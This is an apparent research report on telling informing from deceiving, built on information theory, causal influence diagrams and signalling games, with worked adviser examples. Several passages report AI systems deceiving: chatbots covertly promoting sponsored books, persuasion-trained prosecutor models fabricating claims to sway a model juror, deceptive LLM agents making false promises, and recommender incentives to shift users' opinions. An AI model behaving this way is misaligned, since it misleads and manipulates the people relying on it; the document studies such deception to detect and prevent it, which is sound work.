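# Informing as the transmission of information about the world through a message

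## Why informing and deceiving are hard to tell apart

Informing and deceiving both use a message to change a listener's beliefs. A sender informs by passing on something about the world, and deceives by leading the listener to believe something the sender does not believe, usually for some gain. Philosophers have long argued over how to distinguish the two, and this has become an engineering problem now that companies train AI systems to advise, negotiate and persuade. One proposal, based on information theory (the mathematics of communication), is that influence on a listener is legitimate when the change in the listener's belief carries information about the true state of the world, rather than content the sender chose for its own ends.

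A customer asks an adviser whether a vacuum cleaner is reliable, and the adviser says it is. The customer had thought it 50% likely to be reliable, now thinks it 90% likely, and buys it. In one case, the adviser had checked the repair records and would have said "unreliable" if they had been bad. In another, the adviser earns a commission and would have praised the machine whatever the records showed. The words, the shift in belief and the purchase are the same in both cases. The cases differ in what the adviser would have said about a bad machine, which the customer never sees.

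In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested something close to the commission case by having 2,012 frequent e-book readers each pick a book to receive. The experimenters secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Among readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would give. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. Because the sponsorship was random, it didn't indicate whether a book was good or would suit the reader. The chatbots may well have told readers true things about the books they promoted, but the sponsor's side determined which books those were.

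### The causal chain

Five variables describe cases like these. The world state W is the fact the message is about, here whether the machine is reliable. The sender's evidence S is what the sender observes or believes about W (the repair records, as the adviser reads them), and it may be wrong. The message M is what the sender transmits. The listener's belief B is the set of probabilities the listener assigns to the possible world states after the message. The sender's goal G is what the sender wants the listener to believe or do. Each is a variable in the sense that it could have taken another value, and they form a chain:

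W → S → M → B → the listener's action

An honest adviser's message, M, depends on S, which depends on W, while the commission-taker's message depends on G, which has its own arrow into M. The two chains are identical from M onward, so inspecting the customer's belief or a single message cannot show which adviser the customer met.

*Attention to Entropic Communication* (2023) models how Alice constructs a false message so that Bob will take the action that is best for her. She can do this without knowing what Bob believed beforehand. The message she needs follows from her own knowledge and utility, so it carries traces of both. Bob has little hope of detecting these traces in one message, but over many he may notice that the beliefs she gives him lead to bad predictions.

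### Incentives and delicate state

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of such a chain that also includes an agent's choice and objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow from X to Y means X directly affects Y. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

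A designer can read incentives off the diagram without knowing any of the numbers. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when it can change its utility through that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with a man deciding whether to run his lawn sprinkler. He has a control incentive on the grass but not on the weather. He would gain from controlling the weather, but no arrow leads to it from the sprinkler. The incentive is more worrying in a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system can gain by changing opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions and make the next click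 easier to predict. The diagram shows that this incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) built a training method on this analysis. The designer marks part of the environment as *delicate* and trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through that part. Delicate state is "subtle", meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and "manipulable", meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

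The calculation goes as follows. Call the delicate part Z. The designer picks a default action, ideally one from a policy already known to be trustworthy, and estimates the value that Z would take if the agent did that. Each candidate action *a* then gets the score

U(*a*, Z under the default action)

so that the rest of the world responds to *a* while Z stays where the default would have left it. Nothing the agent does to Z can raise its score. Where nobody can simulate the default policy, the designer can fall back on a rule for how Z usually changes, or simply freeze Z at its present value.

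In the paper's toy example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and compute rewards as though the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing even if the agent pushes, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short way. It has no incentive to change the delicate state or to protect it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast this with impact penalties, which would give a recommender a reason to stop its users from developing new interests.

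The method also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom damage it. In a simulated recommender system, path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift of users' preferences, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

### When the listener's belief is delicate

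Beliefs look like a natural thing to mark, so suppose the designer of an AI adviser marks B, the customer's belief. The adviser chooses a report, M, and its reward depends on what the customer does. Before the marking, the path from M through B to the purchase and on to the reward gives the adviser a control incentive on B, and a false report can increase its reward. After the marking, the designer scores every report as though the customer believed what they would have believed under a default message, such as silence. Suppose silence leaves the customer at even odds on whether the product is reliable, and at those odds they don't buy. Then "reliable" and "unreliable" both score as no sale, so the adviser no longer gains anything by lying.

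Suppose an adviser is trained with a score that leaves out any effect a message has through changing what the customer believes. This removes the incentive to deceive, but it also removes the incentive to tell the truth, because a true report makes the customer better off by changing what the customer believes. Rewarding the adviser for how satisfied the customer is a year later does not help, since the score still leaves that change out. Every message gets the same score, so training gives the adviser no reason to look at the repair records before reporting on them.

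Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, encountered this problem in two small games. In their war game, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who wants to attack only a weak sender sees the move. The sender earns 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which for a weak sender is retreating. Without intervention, the sender learns to always defend, so a weak sender passes for a strong one. When the experimenters cut the path from the sender's move to the opponent's decision, the move can affect only the 1 point, and a weak sender honestly retreats. But this success depends on the payoffs, which happen to give the sender a separate reason to make the revealing move.

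In Sahbane and colleagues' betting game, the sender sees a number X, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to a listener, who bets on X. The sender gains when the bet is right, except that one time in ten it can gain more if the listener bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The sender's message affects its reward only through the listener's bet. When their method cut that path, every policy was equally good, and the sender learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues say that the method stops an agent from persuading, teaching or coordinating as well as from deceiving.

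Rewarding a speaker for changing a listener's belief can encourage deception. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with a larger model as the juror. Apart from a small formatting bonus, the reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial one, however the prosecutor produced the change. Over 100 training steps against a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutors' fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Larger shifts in the juror's belief were associated with fabrication and misrepresentation, but also with some legitimate strategies, such as logical appeals.

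Sahbane and colleagues also tried a more precise method, *shielding*, in which a monitor tests each new policy for deception and keeps a safe one in place if the new one fails. Their shielded senders learned the best honest policy in both games. But the monitor needs a definition of deception, so shielding presupposes an answer to what separates informing from deceiving. They used one possible definition, under which a sender is deceptive if it intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener holds a false belief, and the sender does not share that belief.

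### Entropy and mutual information

The information-theoretic proposal needs a way to measure how much a message has to do with the world. The starting point is *entropy*, the uncertainty in a variable, counted in bits:

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where the sum runs over the possible values of W. For a fair coin each side has probability ½ and log₂ ½ is −1, so the entropy is ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

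*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(W; M) = H(W) − H(W | M)

Here H(W | M) is the average uncertainty about W that remains once the message is known. Let W be the toss of a fair coin and M a report of it. If the report is always right, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reporter says "heads" every time, the report doesn't reduce the uncertainty and the mutual information is 0. If the reporter gets one toss in ten wrong, at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses the same quantity for the information a listener can expect per message.

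Suppose a toss landed heads and the listener trusts whatever the report says. The perfect reporter says "heads", and so does the one who never looks. Either way the listener becomes certain and is right, yet the perfect reporter conveys one bit and the other conveys none. This is because mutual information is a property of the *channel*, the whole rule that links world states to messages, not of any single message. The two vacuum-cleaner advisers also differed in their channels. The same formula applies to the listener's beliefs, B. If the listener learns about W only through M, then I(W; B) is at most I(W; M), and I(W; B) is zero for a listener who ignores a perfect report.

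In the betting game, the three equally likely numbers have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and an honest sender conveys all of it. A sender who names the next number up one time in ten, when that pays better, conveys 1.12 bits and leaves the listener with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Those 0.47 bits are still present in the message as variation, but they reflect G, the sender's opportunity to gain. A sender whose reports are unrelated to X, which can result from cutting the path, conveys zero bits. By this measure, the occasional deceiver leaves the listener far better informed than that sender does.

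### Four views

On the *information view*, influence is legitimate when the change in B carries information about W rather than content that comes from G. On the *accuracy view*, it is legitimate when the message brings B closer to the truth. On the *sender's-belief view*, legitimacy depends on whether the sender tries to make the listener believe something that the sender's own evidence S has not led it to believe. On the *interests view*, it depends on who gains from what the listener goes on to do.

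## The information view: beliefs that come to depend on the facts

On the information view, whether a speaker informs a listener depends on what the listener would have believed had the facts been different. An adviser who checks the repair records and an adviser on commission may both praise a reliable vacuum cleaner. Had the machine been unreliable, the first adviser's customer would have ended up doubtful, while the second's would have been just as confident. So only the first adviser informs the customer, even though both praise a reliable machine.

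An investigator can establish this without knowing what either adviser had in mind, by sending in good and bad machines and recording whether customers' confidence depends on the machine's quality. Other ways of drawing the line rely on things that are harder to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often separate manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. Researchers disagree about how to apply that distinction in practice.

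*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measures something close to what the information view needs. Language-model agents sent each other messages and then chose to cooperate or defect, so the relevant fact was the sender's next move. A message from a cooperative or neutral agent reduced uncertainty about that move by about half a bit, while a message from an agent with a deceptive persona reduced it by 0.02 bits. Most of the deceptive agents' messages were false promises, 89% in rounds where they then defected and 75% in rounds where they cooperated, so a promise gave the other player almost no help in predicting the move. The calculation used only messages and moves, not the agents' intentions.

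### Dretske on information

The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out the underlying idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which treats information as an objective relation between events. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a thermometer that reads 72°F in a room at that temperature. The thermometer carries no information about another room that also happens to be at 72°F, because it would have given the same reading if that room had been colder. Dretske also considers someone who describes your future correctly from tea leaves. This isn't communication unless the leaves somehow depend on what you are going to do. Similarly, when the commission-taker praises a good machine, the praise is true only by luck.

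Dretske's definition is strict. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. It follows that there is no false information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. With a cutoff of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each at 0.91, but not the information that s is both. This cutoff would also violate what he called the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of a copy loses nothing. If each of two links in a chain is 91% reliable, the chain as a whole can fall below 90%. Any cutoff below 1 would be arbitrary too. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know it is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

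In *Probability and information*, Suppes called this requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. An obvious objection is that nothing is ever certain enough to meet it. Dretske replied that every measurement takes some conditions as fixed, since everything would be noise if every logical possibility counted. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could break, but engineers ignore that possibility when they calculate how much information the needle provides.

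That reply matters a lot for advisers. The word "reliable" carries information about the machine for someone who takes it for granted that the adviser has no commission, but it may not for someone who treats a commission as a real possibility. Dretske admitted that what to treat as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter, so what counts as information on this view is partly pragmatic too.

Dretske also required that the information cause the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If you hear that pattern and conclude that your friend has arrived, the information caused your belief, unless any knock would have convinced you. Similarly, an adviser might quote accurate repair figures for a machine, but the customer might ignore them and be persuaded by the adviser's warm manner. The message then carries information about the machine, but the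 customer's belief does not depend on it. This is a reason to measure the listener's belief as well as the message.

The listener need not be a good judge of advisers, though. Dretske's gullible man would believe you if you told him there were three elephants in your backyard, but he still knows they are there when he sees them, whatever else might have convinced him. Likewise, a trusting customer can learn from an honest adviser, even if the customer would also have believed a dishonest one.

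### Lewis and Skyrms on signals

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis supplied the standard model of how signals come to carry information. In his signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. *Signals that make a Difference*, by Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, illustrates the game with Paul Revere's warning system in the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the steeple if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. Revere, watching from the opposite shore, would warn the countryside accordingly. The opposite code would have worked just as well, so the lanterns got their meaning from the way the two men used them.

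Lewis assumed rational players. In *Signals* (2008, final version 2010), Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution and trial-and-error learning, so the model also covers monkeys and bacteria. In the simplest game, learners who just repeat what has succeeded before end up with a working code with probability one. *The flow of information in signaling games* shows how signals that carry no information at first can acquire it.

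Skyrms measured information by how far a signal shifts the probabilities of the possible states. For each state, the shift is

log₂ P(state | signal) − log₂ P(state)

If land and sea were equally likely and one lantern makes land certain, the shift for land is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The *informational content* of the signal is the list of shifts, one for each state. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, considers a monkey's alarm call where the possibilities are an eagle, a leopard, a snake or no predator. The list might be ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩. If the four were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears this call should assign them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%.

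Skyrms counted any change in probability as information, so the certainty that Dretske required became a special case. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, still uses this measure as the field's standard. The information in a signal is the average of its shifts over the states, weighted by each state's probability given the signal. Averaging again over the signals, as Calcott and colleagues do, gives the mutual information, I(W;M).

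Dretske had warned against relying on such averages. One can average how much information two messages carry, but not what they are about. For example, there is no average of the news that your grandmother had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married. The information view still works despite this limitation if someone first specifies W, the fact the listener needs to be informed about.

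Skyrms's probabilities are objective: they describe how often each state holds when the sender uses a signal. A receiver may respond as though the probabilities were different. *Problems for Predictive Information* describes a case from the Sandhills of North Carolina, where harmless scarlet kingsnakes mimic the bright bands of venomous coral snakes. The coral snakes died out there around 1960, but the mimicry kept working, and over the following decades the kingsnakes evolved to resemble them more closely. Bright bands now indicate that a snake is harmless, but other animals still avoid banded snakes as though they were venomous. So a signal can carry information that its receivers get backwards. Mutual information measures how strongly two things are related but not in which direction, so detecting this kind of error requires a test of accuracy.

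### Information without truth or falsity

A more basic objection is that information of this kind isn't yet *content*, something that can be true or false. Skyrms had suggested that a signal's propositional content is whatever its list of shifts does not rule out. If a call reduces the probability of snakes and of safety to zero, it means "eagle or leopard".

Birch showed that, on Skyrms's account, no signal can be false. A signal rules out a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero, which means that no sender ever uses the signal in that state. But the signal would be false only if some sender did use it in that state. Vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. On this account, the call means "leopard or cheetah" and is true, although it is natural to call it a mistake. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a child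 learning the word "dog" from someone who points to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the rest of the time. The frequencies don't show whether the speaker sometimes lies or the word means "probably a dog, possibly a tree".

In a passage quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it moves a probability in the wrong direction, for instance by raising the probability of a state that does not hold. A signal can do this without being false. If a forecaster has only the words "wet" and "dry", an honest "wet" on a rainy day also raises the probability of snow. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that such misinformation occurs whenever a sender uses one signal for several states.

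Shea and colleagues propose a second kind of content, *functional content*, alongside informational content. It depends on which states of the world help to keep a signal in use. In one of their examples, male animals send a costly signal of quality to females, who want to mate only with high-quality males. Some low-quality males send it too, until a signaller is as likely to be low-quality as high-quality. The signal then rules nothing out, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. But only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than they would be without signalling, so the signal's functional content is "high quality", which is false when a low-quality male sends it.

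Birch proposes instead that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries, as in a used-car salesman's opening claim. They suggest determining content from situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" wouldn't get its meaning from the boy who cried wolf even if false alarms outnumbered real ones. Isaac (2018), by contrast, argues that content can be derived from information alone, and that standard information theory already contains an adequate account of it.

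The objection is less serious for the information view than for a theory of meaning. The listener's belief B consists of probabilities about W, so it can be wrong whether or not the message has content. On the information view, we can distinguish the two advisers without settling what the word "reliable" means. But we can't call the commission-taker a liar; we can only say that their words carry no information about the machine. To call a particular message false, we need functional content or something like it.

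Someone must also specify which facts matter, because almost any message carries information about something. When a guest in one of Dretske's examples says he won't come to a party, his words may also carry the information that he can speak English. If the commission-taker praises exactly the machines that pay a commission, the praise carries perfect information about whether a machine pays one.

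### The criterion

Dretske gives us the idea of dependence, Skyrms a way to measure it in bits, and Calcott and colleagues a way to check that it runs through the signal. None of them proposed a test of legitimate influence. We built the test that follows, and the measure of the sender's goal that goes with it, from their ideas.

The criterion is I(W;B), the number of bits that the listener's belief carries about the world state. A message informs to the extent that it makes this number larger. When the listener learns about W only from the sender, the message sets a ceiling on this number, and the sender's evidence sets one on the message:

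I(W;B) ≤ I(W;M) ≤ I(W;S)

Suppose a good machine and a bad one lead the adviser to say the same thing. A customer who hears only the adviser has no way of telling them apart. Each link in the chain can blur a distinction or add errors, but it can't restore a distinction that an earlier link has lost. To prove this for the last link, count the information that M and B together carry about W in two ways:

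I(W;M) + I(W;B | M) = I(W;B) + I(W;M | B)

Once we know M, the belief B gives no further information about W, so the second term on the left is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(W;B) cannot exceed I(W;M).

The losses add up quickly. Suppose an adviser misreads one repair record in ten and a customer mishears one message in ten, both at random, and good and bad machines are equally common. The message then carries 0.53 bits about the machine, but the customer's belief carries only 0.32 bits. The customer is wrong 18% of the time, because two errors cancel out. Dretske makes the same point in terms of probability with his example of two 91% links.

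The ceiling no longer applies if the customer has another source. A customer who has read the repair records in a magazine can ignore an adviser who praises everything and still have beliefs that follow W perfectly, which gives one bit of information. That bit should not be credited to the adviser. Simoes (2024) warns that the standard information measures can mislead in this way when two variables have a hidden common cause.

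Calcott and colleagues illustrate the problem with an organism that responds to a cue from its environment. One internal signal passes the cue on and triggers the response. A second signal is an exact copy of the first but has no effect on the response. If the cue is present a fifth of the time, both signals carry 0.72 bits of information about the response. They then calculate how much information each signal gives about the response when an experimenter sets that signal by hand, regardless of the cue. The figure stays at 0.72 bits for the first signal, because changing it still changes the response, but falls to zero for the copy. They describe the copy as *carrying* information about the response without any information *flowing* from it.

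The same remedy works for advice. An experimenter can withhold the message, or replace it with one drawn at random from the sender's usual mix, and measure I(W;B) again. The drop is the message's contribution. I(W;B) falls from one bit to zero if an honest adviser is the customer's only source, but doesn't change for the customer with the magazine. The experimenter must impose the silence, because a silence the adviser chooses may be informative, for instance if the adviser goes quiet only about bad machines.

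Withholding a message and randomising it can give different measures of its contribution. If a customer has read the magazine but also gives some weight to the adviser, random advice will make that customer's beliefs less accurate than silence would. When an honest adviser repeats what the customer has already read, withholding the advice makes no difference, so its measured contribution is zero. Telling people what they already know is legitimate, so a low score on the criterion shows that a message did not inform, but not that the sender did anything wrong. Judging the sender's conduct requires a second measure.

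### Three senders

The second measure is I(G;M | W), the information that a message carries about the sender's goal once we know the state of the world. We call this the *goal term* and I(W;M) the *world term*. In *Attention to Entropic Communication*, a dishonest sender's utility affects the message, and the goal term measures that effect in bits.

In another example constructed for this report, a product is good or bad (W), and the sender either earns a commission for selling it or does not (G). Two separate tosses of a fair coin determine W and G. The *reporter* says "good" when the product is good. The *promoter* says "good" when there is a commission. The *opportunist* says "good" when the product is good or there is a commission, and so says "bad" only about bad products that carry no commission.

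| Sender | World term (bits) | Goal term (bits) | Entropy of the message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Promoter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.811 |

The opportunist says "good" three-quarters of the time, which gives the message an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the product is good, the message is always "good". If the product is bad, the message depends entirely on the commission and carries one bit about it. The two cases are equally common, so the goal term averages 0.5 bits, and the remaining 0.311 bits are about the product.

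Skyrms's lists show where those 0.311 bits come from. The opportunist's "good" raises the probability of a good product only from 50% to 67%. Its list is ⟨0.415, −0.585⟩, and it carries 0.08 bits on average. "Bad" makes a bad product certain and carries a full bit. Four-fifths of the information the listener can get from the opportunist comes from the quarter of messages that are "bad."

In all three cases, the world term and the goal term add up to the entropy of the message, because the product and the commission together determine the message. Real senders also make mistakes, which add a third term, H(M | W, G). For an adviser who has no commission but gets one product in ten wrong, the goal term is zero and the third term is 0.47 bits. Such mistakes make the adviser less informative, but they don't count as content from the adviser's goal.

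The goal term has to take the state of the world into account. Suppose a sender tells the truth when there is no commission and says the opposite when there is one. This sender says "good" half the time with or without a commission, so the message alone gives no information about the goal, and I(G;M) is zero. But anyone who knows that the product is bad can infer a commission from the word "good", and the goal term is one bit.

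Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses information theory for a different purpose, to study deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves as if it had goals that it doesn't have, which Young describes as entropy between the system's true goals and its observable behaviour. There is no such entropy in the promoter's case, because anyone who knew the promoter's rule could work out the commission from every message. A sender can be transparent in this sense and still tell the listener nothing about the product.

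### Where to draw the line

One option is to call influence legitimate when the world term passes a threshold. The *rate-distortion function*, which Martínez describes in *Deception as Cooperation*, could provide a non-arbitrary threshold. It gives the smallest number of bits a receiver needs to keep average losses below a chosen level. In a game with three equally likely states, a receiver needs 1.58 bits to act correctly every time, while a receiver with no information is, at best, wrong two times in three. The threshold could then depend on how much error the listener can tolerate.

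But a threshold on the world term can't distinguish a careless sender from one biased by a commission. A reporter with no commission who gets 18.4% of products wrong, at random, has a world term of 0.311 bits, the same as the opportunist's. The reporter's errors fall equally on good and bad products, while the opportunist's all favour the sale. A customer who buys whenever the opportunist says "good" makes the wrong choice on 25% of products, always by buying a bad one.

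The ratio of the world term to the two terms combined does distinguish the careless reporter, who scores 100%, from the opportunist, who scores 38%. But the ratio depends on how often the temptation arises. If only one product in a hundred pays a commission, the opportunist scores 96%, while still praising every product that pays one. A sender could therefore score well by saving its dishonesty for rare occasions, which may be the most profitable ones. The ratio is also undefined for a sender who always says the same thing.

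The remaining option is to require a goal term of zero. Dretske's argument against arbitrary cutoffs supports this choice, because only zero separates messages that the sender's goal affects from messages that it doesn't. But a zero goal term isn't enough for informing, since a sender who speaks at random also has one. On the most defensible version of the information view, therefore, a message informs when it increases I(W;B), and its influence is legitimate when the goal term is zero.

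The second part works better if it applies to beliefs instead of messages, so that I(G;B | W) must be zero. A doctor who wants to keep a patient calm may choose gentler words than one who doesn't. The words then depend on the doctor's goal, but if the patient ends up with the same belief about the diagnosis either way, the patient is no less informed.

Even so, real cases will seldom meet the standard exactly, which is also Suppes's complaint about Dretske. Anyone who uses it will have to tolerate small departures, and how small is a practical choice that should depend on the stakes. A tolerance based on an average has the same weakness as the ratio, so it should apply separately to the occasions on which the sender has something to gain.

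The goal also has to vary. An adviser who earns a commission on every machine and praises every machine has a goal term of zero simply because the goal never varies. To find the commission's influence, an investigator has to remove the commission in some cases and see what the adviser says. Salvi and colleagues could detect the sponsor's influence because they picked the sponsored books at random.

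The result also depends on what the investigator counts as the adviser's goal, G. An honest adviser wants the customer to believe what the repair records seem to show. If G includes that wish, any misreading of the records affects the goal term, and honest error looks like manipulation. The investigator can avoid this by varying the commission while keeping the adviser's evidence fixed.

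## The accuracy view: beliefs that end up closer to the truth

Suppose an adviser checks the repair records of every machine, then calls the good ones "unreliable" and the bad ones "reliable". Anyone who knew this rule could work out the truth from each message, so I(W;M) is a full bit, just as it is for an honest adviser. Swapping every message for its opposite never changes mutual information, because the formula depends on which messages go with which states, not on what the words mean.

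A trusting customer ends up confident about every bad machine and doubtful about every good one. I(W;B) doesn't reveal the problem. It is also 1 bit, because the customer's belief depends perfectly on the machine, even though the belief is always wrong. If the adviser does this whether or not there is a commission, the goal term is zero, so the adviser passes both parts of the information view's test.

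On the accuracy view, influence is legitimate when it brings the listener's belief closer to the truth, which this adviser plainly fails to do. But the view requires a measure of how close a belief is to the truth, and that is harder to find when there are more than two possibilities.

### Measuring closeness to the truth

Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that holds or raises the probability of one that doesn't. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that raising the probability of a false state is not enough to mislead. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You find nothing under the third cup, so your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of the first cup has gone up even though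 the ball isn't there. Skyrms's test therefore implies that you have been misled, although you have only ruled out a cup that was empty.

The test also gives strange results when a listener's beliefs change in several steps. Suppose the first of three possible states is the true one, and the listener's probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and then to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step raises the probability of a false state, so each counts as misleading. Yet together the two steps raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false ones.

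Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate. A *scoring rule* measures accuracy. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the listener gave to the true state. In base 2, a listener who was certain of the truth scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 10% scores −3.32. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the listener's probabilities and the right answers, which are 1 for the true state and 0 for the others, so lower is better. In the cup game, the log score improves from −1.58 to −1 and the Brier score from 0.67 to 0.5.

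Both rules are *proper*, which means people get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008), researchers first thought of such rules as a way of rewarding experts for their probabilities, and weather forecasters were using them long before computers produced the forecasts. Philosophers still disagree about which rule measures accuracy best. Fallis and Lewis take no side, because the empty cup brings you closer to the truth under all the proposed rules.

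Skyrms described a game in which every signal is deceptive by his definition, and offered it to refute Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Applying their correction, Fallis and Lewis conclude that none of these signals misleads anyone, because each one rules out a false state.

### The average gain in accuracy

The log score makes it possible to say exactly how accuracy and information are related. Suppose the listener starts with the correct probabilities, p(w). After message m, the correct probability of state w is p(w | m), while the listener's is q(w | m). If w holds, the listener's score changes by

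log₂ q(w | m) − log₂ p(w)

Adding and subtracting log₂ p(w | m) splits this into two parts:

[log₂ p(w | m) − log₂ p(w)] − [log₂ p(w | m) − log₂ q(w | m)]

The first bracket is Skyrms's shift in probability, and its average over all states and messages is I(W;M). The average of the second bracket, for a given message, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the correct probabilities and the listener's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. So

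average gain in log score = I(W;M) − average divergence

Mutual information is what a listener could gain from the messages, and the divergence is what the listener loses by misreading them. For the adviser who reverses everything, I(W;M) is 1 bit. A customer who gives each message 90% credence leaves 10% for the truth, so the divergence is 3.32 bits and the gain is −2.32 bits. A customer who knows the rule has zero divergence and gains the full bit, although every message is false. A customer who ignores an honest adviser and stays at 50% has a divergence of 1 bit and gains nothing.

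Bröcker proved a similar result for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives the best expected score only to the correct probabilities. Under such a rule, a forecaster's average score depends on how uncertain the outcome is, how well the forecasts separate different outcomes, and how far the stated probabilities depart from the observed frequencies. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that, for the log score, the general formulas for entropy and divergence become the standard ones of information theory. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen apply the log-based version to hydrological forecasts and distinguish "correct information" from "wrong information".

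The opportunist also praises bad products when there is a commission, and their messages carry 0.311 bits about the product. A *calibrated listener* puts the probability that the product is good at 67% after "good" and 0% after "bad", because those are the true frequencies. The other listeners in the table give every message the same credence.

| Listener | Gain in log score (bits) | Improvement in Brier score |
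|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.311 | 0.167 |
| 75% credence in each message | 0.189 | 0.125 |
| 90% credence | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| 95% credence | −0.136 | 0.045 |
| 100% credence | −∞ | 0 |

The opportunist's messages are true 75% of the time, but even a listener who gives each message 75% credence loses 0.122 bits, by trusting "good" too much and "bad" too little. At 90% credence, the listener loses most of the available information. Above about 92%, the listener would have a better log score without the adviser.

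The listener at 95% loses accuracy by the log score but still gains by the Brier score. The log score's penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit as the listener approaches certainty, while the Brier score's penalty has a maximum. Bröcker warns that the ranking of miscalibrated forecasters can depend on which score is used, because one forecaster's poor calibration may outweigh another's lack of information.

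Simply choosing a rule would be the wrong way to settle this, because the customer's decision is what matters to them. Suppose a good machine is worth 1 to the customer and a bad one costs them 4, so buying makes sense only above 80% credence that the machine is good. Without advice, the customer stays at 50% and doesn't buy. A customer whose credence rises to 90% when the opportunist says "good" buys each time and loses 0.5 per consultation on average, even though both scores in the table improve. A calibrated listener who hears "good" only reaches 67%, so they don't buy and lose nothing.

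For calibrated listeners, though, the average gain can't be negative under any proper rule, because there is no divergence to subtract. At worst it is zero, when the message tells them nothing. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* points out that every decision problem gives rise to its own proper scoring rule, so calibrated listeners never do worse on average for having heard a message, whatever decision they face and whatever the sender wants.

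The listener has this protection even with wrong starting beliefs about the world, at least when accuracy is measured by the log score. Suppose a customer thinks that 90% of products are good, when only half are, but knows exactly how the opportunist behaves and applies Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence). After "good", this customer is 95% confident, the same as the listener in the table who lost 0.136 bits. But after "bad", the customer becomes certain that the product is bad, and the average gain is 0.636 bits. In general, a listener who understands the sender's rule gains at least I(W;M) on average, even with the wrong starting probabilities, so the risk comes from misunderstanding the sender.

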